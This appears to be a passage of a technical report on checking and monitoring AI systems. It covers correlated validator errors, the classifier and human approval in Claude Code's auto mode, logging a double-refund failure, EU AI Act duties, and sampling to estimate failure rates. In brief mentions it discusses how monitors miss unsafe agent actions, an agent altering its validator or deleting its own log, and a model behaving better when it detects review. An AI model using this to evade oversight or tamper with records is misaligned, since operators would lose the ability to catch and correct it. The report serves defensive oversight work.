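Engineers made the same assumption about *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, show why independence is attractive. If three versions each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, two or more will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion.

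Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on another million inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked 28th version.

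Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a wrong result in borderline cases because of rounding. Programs with quite different faults also failed on the same inputs.

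Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the experiment had used a casual process, too few acceptance tests and too small a program. They pointed to their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which programmers removed 82 faults from six versions before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

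In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that the Los Angeles study had compared faults but had not tested whether the programs failed independently. They added that their programs had failed less often than those in the earlier Los Angeles experiments with published failure rates. They also said that a NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, had reached the same conclusion as theirs with 20 other programs. John Kelly, one of their critics, had taken part in that study.

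Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about independence. Their critics might still have been right that a stricter process would produce fewer shared failures, but neither side had tested that.

The experiment also shows that voting can reduce failures even when the versions are not fully independent. A single version failed on about one in 1,400 inputs on average, while groups of three that voted failed on about one in 25,000. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the groups would have failed on about one in 900,000. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of nearly 20, but a designer who assumed independence would have expected a factor of more than 600.

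A designer can't easily find out by testing whether very reliable programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider versions of a program that each fail once in 10,000 hours but fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and a designer who then assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

### Shared errors among language models

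Language models have made it easy to produce extra versions of a program and to add more judges. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with extra versions again. But different models often make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time in one collection of results and 60 per cent in another. More accurate models had more errors in common.

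Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to show how much this matters. If two validators miss errors at rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

**probability that both miss an error = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))**

If two validators each miss 10 per cent of errors, the share that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With no correlation, both miss 1 per cent of errors. With a correlation of 0.44, both miss 5 per cent, so the second validator catches only half of the errors the first missed.

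Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether statements were true. When the models answered in writing, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.25. In the example with 2 per cent errors, validators with that correlation would let through errors in 0.065 per cent of all outputs, about three times as many as independent validators would.

Using models from different families helped only a little. When the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal states, mixing families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the states. The models' individual accuracy varied so much that it often mattered more than their family.

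Adding more judges has limited value too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, and a formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

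**9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2**

Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. People interpret many of the sentences in different ways, so a clearer task would produce fewer errors. But Kohli also found about two effective votes when the models had to choose the better of two replies.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent.

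A classifier and a model judge can make the same mistakes even though they work differently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 mistakes by a trained classifier on conversations about health. Three model judges repeated the classifier's mistake in 56 per cent of their verdicts, compared with the 28 per cent expected if their errors were independent. A judge reviewing the classifier's work would therefore have caught less than half of these mistakes. On the 12 mistakes where the classifier was most confident, the judges made the same mistake in 32 of 36 verdicts.

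An operator who wants a more independent second check should therefore choose one that uses different evidence from the first. A database lookup can fail, but a persuasive message from a customer won't make it confirm a false refund claim.

### A validator for a coding agent

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command and file change by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks dangerous ones. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

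The classifier works in two stages. According to gu-log (2026), a technology blog, the first stage alone raised false alarms on 8.5 per cent of 10,000 real actions, and the full system on only 0.4 per cent. But the full system missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, while the first stage alone missed 6.6 per cent. This trade-off is expected when a second validator reviews only what the first one flags. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* also gives the 17 per cent figure, but with so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

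Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent per action, a session with 100 actions has a 33 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms are independent. The checks also cause some delay and use extra tokens, the pieces of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use. Anthropic describes the number of extra tokens as small, and in August 2026 it stopped charging Claude Code subscribers on its main plans for these tokens.

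The classifier did much worse in an outside test with deliberately vague instructions. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the classifier let through 81 per cent of the actions it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 20 per cent of the harmless ones. The tasks involved cleaning up files and cancelling jobs, and the instructions often didn't make clear which files or jobs the user meant. The classifier's true error rate depends on what people ask the agent to do, so neither set of figures measures it.

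### People who approve too readily

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the percentage doesn't show by itself that people are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

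Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and people may be more careful with their own files than they are in a test environment. But these weaknesses don't easily explain such a large difference.

The study also found that a tired reviewer adds little to the classifier. The testers rejected only six (5 per cent) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so a system requiring both approvals would still have let through 110. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16.

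People review more critically when the decision is larger and comes up less often. Users reject 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude presents. This suggests that systems should ask for human approval rarely and show the reviewer what matters, such as the amount of a refund beside the price in the records. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands got through.

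### Faults in the validator

A validator is software too, with its own faults and untested cases. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A model judge scored each test conversation, and a separate gate decided whether the conversation passed. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers found 23 defects, but the gate passed every conversation.

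The judge had detected many of the problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about mistakes with the customer's cart or the confirmation of an order. But its scoring form had categories only for understanding the request, personalisation and the brand's tone of voice, so 113 of those conversations lost marks for tone. The scores had no effect on the gate, because its developers had connected it only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, so a better judge would have made no difference until someone connected it to the gate.

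The judge was also weak on problems that developed over several messages. In one conversation, a customer filled a cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and then told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A validator can't spot the danger from the last reply alone, because it has to compare the allergy with what is already in the cart.

Repairing a validator can create new gaps. Apollo Research attacked auto mode's classifier, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the original had caught.

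A validator's measured error rates can also become outdated when the AI system changes. Some developers measure a judge's errors on one version of an agent and use them to correct the judge's scores for the next version. When Li tried this with coding agents, the error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Operators should therefore measure the validator again on outputs from each new version, and keep a record of its decisions so that they can find its mistakes later. They must also ensure that the system being checked cannot alter the validator, its rules or the records it relies on.

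## Logging what the system did

Some bad outputs pass every check, and the operator may not find out until weeks later. Engineers then depend on the system's log. If the log lacks an important detail, they often can't recover it.

### What a log should contain

Suppose that on 3 March a customer tells the shop's AI assistant that a $40 kettle arrived broken, and the shop refunds the kettle twice. Nobody notices until 31 March, when an accountant compares the month's refunds with its sales. A good log of the conversation would contain:

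| Field | Record in this case | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Input and context | One message about one kettle | Did the customer ask for two refunds? |
| Model and prompt versions | Same model since January, new prompt since 2 March | What had changed recently? |
| Generation settings | Temperature 0.7 | Could the same message lead to a different result? |
| Retrieved documents | The current returns policy | Did the assistant have the right rules? |
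| Tool calls and results | First refund request: no reply after 10 seconds. Second request: "paid" | Why did the assistant ask twice? |
| Validator decisions | Both requests passed, since $40 matches the order | Why did no check stop the second refund? |
| Final action | Two requests for $40, and a message promising one refund | What did the system do, and what did it tell the customer? |
| Later outcome | Accountant found the error on 31 March | How much did it cost, and how long did it go unnoticed? |

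The new prompt included an instruction to try again whenever a tool didn't reply. The validator compared each request with the price of the kettle but didn't check the total of the two requests. Without the tool results in the log, an engineer would see two identical requests and might blame the model for the repetition.

The later outcome is easy to leave out of the log because nobody knows it when the conversation ends. The shop can add it only if the conversation and the accounts share an order number. AAI Institute's *Record keeping*, a guide to the European rules, recommends logging the changes that users make to outputs. These can show signs of trouble sooner. If an employee rewrites the assistant's draft before sending it, the edit may reveal an error that nobody reported.

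The assistant's log still doesn't show what happened to the first request, but the payment service's log shows that the service paid the refund and its reply got lost. To combine the two logs, the engineer needs an identifier that both systems attach to the same request. Times alone can mislead because the two systems' clocks may differ. If the assistant sent its requests at 10:00:00 and 10:00:10, and the payment service's clock was 15 seconds fast, a payment made at 10:00:01 would be logged at 10:00:16 and appear to come after the second request.

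Rao and colleagues list such fragmented logging among the barriers to monitoring in their March 2026 NIST report. They add that where many AI agents work together, communication delays make it impossible to record what they are all doing at the same instant. The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. It collects their views and doesn't measure how often fragmented logs delay a diagnosis.

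Most logs also contain little about the people involved. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns between people and AI systems, such as unclear roles or poor oversight, which the usual log fields don't capture. If an employee had approved the second refund, an investigator couldn't tell from the word "approved" whether the screen had shown the first request or how long the employee had looked at the screen.

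### Why a replay may not fail again

Engineers often investigate a failure by rerunning the system on the recorded input. This works well for most conventional parts. If they give the validator the same two requests, it will pass both every time, which confirms that it doesn't add refunds together.

Replaying the model's part is harder. The live payment service would probably reply normally this time, and might pay a third refund, so the engineers have to supply the recorded results instead. If the model makes a request that it didn't make before, there is no recorded result to supply. OpenAI had this problem when it simulated agents, and used a second model to generate simulated results in place of the missing ones.

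A replay can also miss the failure by chance. A mistake that a model makes once in 1,000 runs will probably not appear in 100 replays. A replay without the mistake is therefore weak evidence that a customer's complaint was wrong.

Recording the random seed makes the model's random choices repeatable, but it doesn't control the small differences in arithmetic that depend on what else a server is processing. In the compiler fault that affected Claude in 2025, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, and the faults in the summer of 2025 produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. To recreate the compiler fault reliably, engineers would have needed to know the type of chip, the model's configuration and how many requests the server had processed together. A company that rents a model from a supplier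 usually can't record these details.

When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations, some failure rates didn't match those of the live service. This happened even though OpenAI owned the model, the servers and the conversations, an advantage most operators lack. A log should therefore hold the full outputs and tool results, so that engineers can understand a failure they can't reproduce.

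### From one failure to a new test

The accountant found one double refund, but the log can reveal the rest. Suppose that engineers search for every order with two refunds and compare the four weeks before the new prompt with the four weeks after:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds due | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Payments made but reply lost | 30 | 40 |
| Double refunds | 1 | 38 |

The new prompt explains nearly all of the increase in double payments, although the payment service also lost more replies in the second period. The assistant paid twice after only one of the 30 lost replies under the old prompt, compared with 38 of the 40 under the new one.

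Real cases are seldom this clear. In OpenAI's data, Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than it changed from that model to the next. Updates to the system prompt during those periods may explain some of the variation. A rise in failures after a release may therefore not have been caused by the release. Operators can compare versions properly only if every record includes the version of each part of the system.

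Operators also need to link users' complaints to their records. In August 2025, Anthropic knew that more people were complaining online, but it had no clear way to connect these complaints to its recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, it didn't immediately suspect the change it had made that day to how it spread its workload. A user who posts "Claude got worse today" doesn't identify a conversation, but a thumbs-down button beside the reply can send the conversation with the complaint. Anthropic says that specific examples from users helped it isolate the faults.

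But complaints are a poor measure of how often a system fails. One participant in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Survey responses can therefore make failures seem more common than they are. Complaints to the shop can instead miss failures, because few customers report receiving too much money.

Once the engineers understand the failure, they can turn it into a test. They build a mock payment service that issues refunds but doesn't reply, give the assistant a complaint about a kettle, and check that the order ends with exactly one refund. They should first run this test on the faulty version. If that version passes repeatedly, the test doesn't reproduce the fault.

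The best fix is probably to give each refund a unique reference number and have the payment service reject any number it has already paid, so that the assistant can retry without issuing a second refund. Engineers then keep the test and run it before every release, in case a later change brings the fault back. They should also write versions of the test for other tools, since an assistant that retries refunds may also order a replacement twice.

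### What a log cannot show

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. The shop's log would help with some much more than others:

| Category | What it covers | What the shop could learn from its log |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | How many refunds match the price paid |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | How often the payment service fails to reply |
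| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How long employees look at a request before approving it |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Which messages try to trick the assistant |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and other rules | Whether required checks took place |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Very little |

Even for functionality, the log records the system's outputs but not whether they are correct. Someone has to check them, but according to research that Rao and colleagues cite, the correct answers for live data are often late, expensive or unavailable.

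A log may not record harm that happens outside the system, such as a fine for a customer who relied on a chatbot's wrong tax deadline. A single record also can't show that a recruitment system scores older applicants slightly lower, because each score may look reasonable on its own. No applicant can tell that anything is wrong either. To detect the pattern, an investigator would have to compare thousands of scores and know the applicants' ages.

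Some uses leave no log that the responsible organisation can read. For example, an employee may paste company documents into a chatbot through a personal account, or a customer may run a downloaded model on a private computer. An agent with permission to edit its own log could also remove evidence from it.

Workshop participants told NIST that they lacked agreed standards for monitoring, and that it was often unclear what to measure or what to do after detecting something unusual. More detailed logs won't solve that problem. The shop could have recorded every refund correctly and still lost money for a month, because nobody had decided to look for orders with two refunds.

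### Storage, security and privacy

Storing ordinary conversations is cheap. A service with 10 million conversations a day, at 20 kilobytes each, would accumulate about 37 terabytes in six months. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing that data would cost about $730 a month. Agents can produce far more data because they read files and run programs. At 10 megabytes per task, six months of data from the same number of tasks would cost about $366,000 a month to store, and analysing it would cost more.

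A detailed log is also attractive to thieves because it may contain customers' addresses, business secrets and passwords that an agent found in a file. Operators can remove passwords before storing log entries, limit who can read the log, and keep a separate record of who reads it.

Privacy rules can make it harder to find faults. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read users' conversations with Claude, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The company says that in 2025 these limits prevented engineers from examining conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the faults. The limits also protected millions of people whose conversations had nothing to do with the faults, so the slower investigation may have been justified.

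OpenAI's simulation study had similar gaps. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, temporary chats, conversations by OpenAI employees, OpenAI's coding product Codex, and requests that other companies' software sent directly to the models. Such gaps can make the estimated failure rate much too low. If a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies that researchers can study and 50 of every 100,000 that they can't, and the replies they can't study make up 40 per cent of the total, the true rate is 26 per 100,000.

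Removing names only partly protects privacy. Rao and colleagues point out that the times and details of someone's activities can identify them, and that automatic filters for personal information often miss sensitive material in sexually explicit stories. Engineers could instead see only summaries of many conversations, as with Anthropic's tool Clio. A summary might show that double refunds were increasing, but it probably wouldn't include the lost reply that explains them.

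### Legal duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires logging and monitoring for *high-risk* systems. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and safety components of products such as medical devices. The shop's refund assistant probably wouldn't count. The Act distinguishes *providers*, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, from *deployers*, who use it in their work.

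In July 2026, the EU postponed some of these duties through an amending regulation, which EUR-Lex, its online law library, publishes in full. As of December 2026, the dates are:

| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
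| 19 | Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months | Same dates as Article 12 |
| 26 | Deployers must monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months | Same dates as Article 12 |
| 72 | Providers must monitor their systems after sale, following a written plan | 2 August 2026 |
| 73 | Providers must report serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |

Articles 72 and 73 weren't postponed, but they probably have little practical effect yet because the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until the later dates. The Act will also exempt most systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

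*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) mostly describes what logs are for and leaves the choice of fields to the provider. Logs must help people identify risks and significant changes, and monitor the system in use. The article is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

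Other laws, especially on data protection, can override the six-month minimum for providers, which activeMind.legal's *Article 19* reproduces. Some failures will take longer than six months to appear. If a customer learns of a wrong tax deadline from a fine eight months later, the provider may already have deleted the record. For deployers, IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove human oversight. A company needs to record who the reviewer was and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

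A provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, but must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later efforts to find the cause. For example, the provider would have to tell them before retraining the model to see whether the failure disappears.

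The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on reporting incidents by August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the July 2026 amendments. Guidance on monitoring plans is due by September 2027.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. Under the Act, a provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the EU has formally adopted for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the only harmonised standard published so far covers quality management and that the rest are still in development. Providers preparing for Article 12 therefore have to decide for themselves what to log, without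 a harmonised logging standard.

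## Sampling outputs, releasing in stages and rolling back

Nobody can review every output of a service with 10 million conversations a day, so operators review a sample and use it to estimate how often the system fails. They can also release a new version to only a few users until they have had time to find its faults by sampling.

### How many outputs to review

Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 outputs and reviewers check 1,000 random outputs a day. They will find at least one failure on only about 10 per cent of days, since 1 − 0.9999^1,000 is 0.095. They need about 30 days for a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

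Measuring the rate takes much longer. After 30 days the reviewers can expect three failures, but a count of three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 48,000 to one in 3,400. To estimate the rate to within 20 per cent, they would need about 100 failures, which would take a million reviews, or nearly three years.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) states that when the failure rate halves, estimating it with the same relative precision takes twice as many reviews. The study compared a model before and after further training. Samples of 2,000 outputs from each version typically contained no failures, so they couldn't show whether the training had made failures rarer. By the rule of three, 2,000 outputs without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 0.15 per cent.

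The size of a service hardly affects the precision of a random sample of its outputs. A sample of 30,000 is about as precise for a service that produces a billion outputs a month as for one that produces a million.

### Choosing which outputs to review

Reviewers can find more failures by looking where failures are likely. Suppose an assistant writes a million replies a day, of which 100 are failures. A cheap classifier marks 10,000 replies as risky, and 90 of the failures are among them. The operator can afford 1,000 reviews a day and could choose them in several ways:

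| Sample | Risky replies reviewed | Failures found per day | Typical error in the estimated daily total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | About 10 | 0.1 | 316 |
| Stratified, in proportion to group size | Exactly 10 | 0.1 | 315 |
| Risk-targeted, half from each group | 500 | 4.5 | 147 |

A *stratified* sample takes a set number of outputs from each group, so small groups always appear. In this example, it contains no more failures than a random sample. The risk-targeted sample contains 45 times as many, so its raw failure rate is 45 times the true rate.

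Weighting corrects this. Each of the 500 risky replies stands for 20 (10,000 / 500), and each of the other 500 stands for 1,980 (990,000 / 500). On average, the risky replies include 4.5 failures a day, which count as 90 (4.5 × 20). The other replies include a failure only about one day in 200, but that failure counts as 1,980, which adds about 10 a day on average. The estimate therefore averages about 100, although it is slightly too low on most days and far too high on a few.

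Because of those rare jumps, it is a mistake to concentrate too heavily on risky outputs. In this example, the estimate is most precise with about 230 risky replies and 770 others. As Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) point out in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, the operator can't work out the best split in advance without knowing the failure rates.

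Marsigli and Lopez de Haro of Amazon propose choosing which outputs to label by dividing them into groups and favouring those in each group that look most likely to be wrong, then reweighting the results to correct for this preference. On one set of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 900 random ones. On a small set of breast cancer data, favouring likely errors without grouping did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combined method did 1.65 times as well as random sampling. On another set of digits, favouring likely errors without grouping beat the combined method.

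The image-sharing company Pinterest uses a targeted sample every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains that an item's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by a risk score. Over a year, the share of violating items in the samples was 6 to 11 times as high as it was when selecting by views alone. In a simulation, moderate targeting narrowed the margin of error by 46 per cent, but extreme targeting produced a margin 2.9 times as wide as moderate targeting did.

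Weighting works only if every output has some known chance of selection. When Akpinar and colleagues tried their detectors on outside collections of conversations, people checked only the replies that the detectors had flagged. The researchers could therefore estimate how many flags were right, but not how many risky replies the detectors had missed.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Many operators use a model judge to grade far more outputs than people could. Its *sensitivity* is the share of failures it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of correct outputs it passes.

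Suppose 0.1 per cent of outputs are failures and the grader has 90 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity. Out of 100,000 outputs, it flags 90 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 correct outputs. It therefore flags 1.09 per cent of outputs, nearly 11 times the true failure rate.

If the operator knows how often the grader makes each mistake, simple algebra recovers the true rate. The flagged share is made up of detected failures and false alarms:

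flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which its inventors published in 1978 for medical screening:

**true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89, or 0.1 per cent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to model judges and adds a method for calculating confidence intervals.

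For rare failures, the correction is very sensitive to the specificity. If the operator assumes a specificity of 99.1 per cent instead of 99, the corrected rate more than doubles to 0.21 per cent, and if they assume 98.9 per cent, it falls below zero.

People would have to check about 38,000 correct outputs to measure the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points. If they instead checked that many random outputs and counted the failures, they could measure the failure rate to within about 0.03 points, which is more precise than the corrected estimate. For failures this rare, the correction can require more human work than it saves.

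Correcting a rate for the judge's errors can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often language models recommended items that weren't in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, the estimate of the judge's specificity used only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

Some researchers replace negative corrected rates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this whenever its judge flagged fewer than 3.2 per cent of cases, because the judge had made three false alarms in 94 labelled examples. But three in 94 is compatible with a false-alarm rate from about 0.7 to 9 per cent, so a corrected rate of zero doesn't mean there were no real cases. The study's confidence intervals allow for this uncertainty.

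Reusing one model's correction for another can make a comparison between them wrong. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 on one model's answers and 1.09 on the other's, where 2 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing. Using the same correction for both models could make the better one appear worse with high confidence. Li's experiment with coding agents showed a similar risk when a developer reuses a correction for a new version.

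### Combining human and automatic grades

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for combining many automatic grades with a few human ones. The method requires no assumptions about how the automatic grader works and no separate estimates of its sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose a grader flags 12 per cent of 100,000 replies as unhelpful. People and the grader then both check another 1,000 random replies. The grader flags 13 per cent of these and people flag 11 per cent. The grader's rate is two points too high on this sample, so the operator subtracts that from the original 12 per cent to get an estimate of 10 per cent.

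The estimate is lower than the 11 per cent that people found because the grader's results suggest that the 1,000 replies happened to be slightly worse than average. A more general formula gives the grader a weight, λ:

**estimate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all the other replies − grader's rate on the sample)**

With λ = 1, this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the grader. *PPI++*, a later version, chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise. If the grader and the people disagreed about 60 of the 1,000 replies, the results would be:

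| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 12% | ±0.2 points, ignoring its bias |
| People alone | 11% | ±1.9 points |
| Original method (λ = 1) | 10% | ±1.5 points |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.66) | 10.3% | ±1.4 points |

The combined estimate with the best weight is about as precise as 2,000 human checks would be without the grader. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even when the grader is biased. But people must check a random sample of the same kind of outputs. If they check only customer complaints, the method will correct the grader's errors on complaints and may make the overall estimate worse.

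*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction. But when the grader is inaccurate, the original form of prediction-powered inference can be less precise than human grades alone (*PPI++*, 2023). In the example with a 0.1 per cent failure rate, it would make the margin of error more than three times as wide. Giving the grader's results the best weight would avoid this, but would save only about 7 per cent of the human work.

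When failures are rare, the grader is more useful for choosing which outputs people should read. Reviewers could check all 1,089 flagged outputs from the earlier example and find 90 failures. If they also checked 3,000 unflagged outputs and found no failures, there would probably be at most about 100 more, for a total of between 90 and 190 in 100,000 outputs. A random sample of 4,089 outputs would contain about four failures, which is compatible with a total of anywhere from 27 to 250.

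It is difficult to estimate how many violations the grader misses. For *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), researchers aimed to have people review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each of several benchmarks. They struggled to find 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of the grader's sensitivity had wide margins of error.

### Detecting drift

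Operators also need to know when the failure rate changes. A *control chart* plots the number of failures found each day and triggers an alarm when that number passes a limit. If people review 1,000 outputs a day and normally find about 10 failures, the operator might set the limit at 20 to allow for chance variation.

A *cumulative sum* can catch a smaller rise by adding up evidence over several days. Each day, the operator adds the number of failures minus 12 to a running total, which never goes below zero, and raises an alarm when the total reaches 12. If the daily counts are 15, 16, 14 and 17, the totals are 3, 7, 9 and 14, so the alarm comes on the fourth day even though no daily count reached 20.

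The table compares the methods when the true failure rate rises from 1 to 1.5 per cent:

| Method | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Control chart, limit of 20 | 290 days | 8 days |
| Control chart, limit of 17 | 37 days | 3 days |
| Cumulative sum | About 300 days | 5 days |

Lowering the limit on the control chart catches the rise sooner but causes eight times as many false alarms. Operators should choose the limit by weighing the work of an unnecessary investigation against the harm from a few more days of failures.

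Pinterest compares seven-day averages. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if each day's estimate is accurate to within 10 per cent, the company can usually detect a week-to-week change of 7.6 per cent. For three types of violation, Pinterest uses 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day and can detect changes of 5 to 6.5 per cent. These figures assume that errors on different days are independent, which Dobi and colleagues describe as the best case.

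A change in the model judge may also trigger an alert. After an alert, Pinterest runs the judge again on the same items and has experts review those that most influence the estimate. Dobi and colleagues say much of the daily variation comes from changes in what people post or from how the judge interprets the rules. A larger sample won't correct errors in that interpretation.

### Dodge's inspection plan

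The idea of adjusting inspection to recent results comes from manufacturing. In 1943, Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Labs, published a plan for products coming off a continuous production line. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes its steps:

1. Inspect every item until a set number in a row are free of defects.
2. Then inspect only a fixed fraction of the items.
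3. On finding a defect, go back to inspecting every item.

Suppose the inspector requires 100 good items in a row before checking only one in ten, and replaces any defective item found with a good one. If 0.1 per cent of items are defective, the inspector checks about 11 per cent of them. The share checked rises to 46 per cent when 2 per cent are defective, and to nearly all when 10 per cent are. The share of defective items leaving the factory peaks at about 1.1 per cent, when about 2 per cent of the items made are defective. At higher defect rates, the extra inspection catches enough defects to bring that share down.

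This limit assumes that each item has the same independent chance of being defective. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that a different limit, 8.2 per cent in this example, holds without that assumption. The worst process makes 100 good items while the inspector is checking everything, then only bad ones until the inspector catches one. On average that takes ten bad items, including the one caught, so nine out of every 110 items leave the factory with a defect.

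An AI model that behaved better when it recognised a reviewer would resemble that process. Operators can reduce this risk by waiting until the model has written its outputs before choosing which ones to review.

### Releasing to a small share of users first

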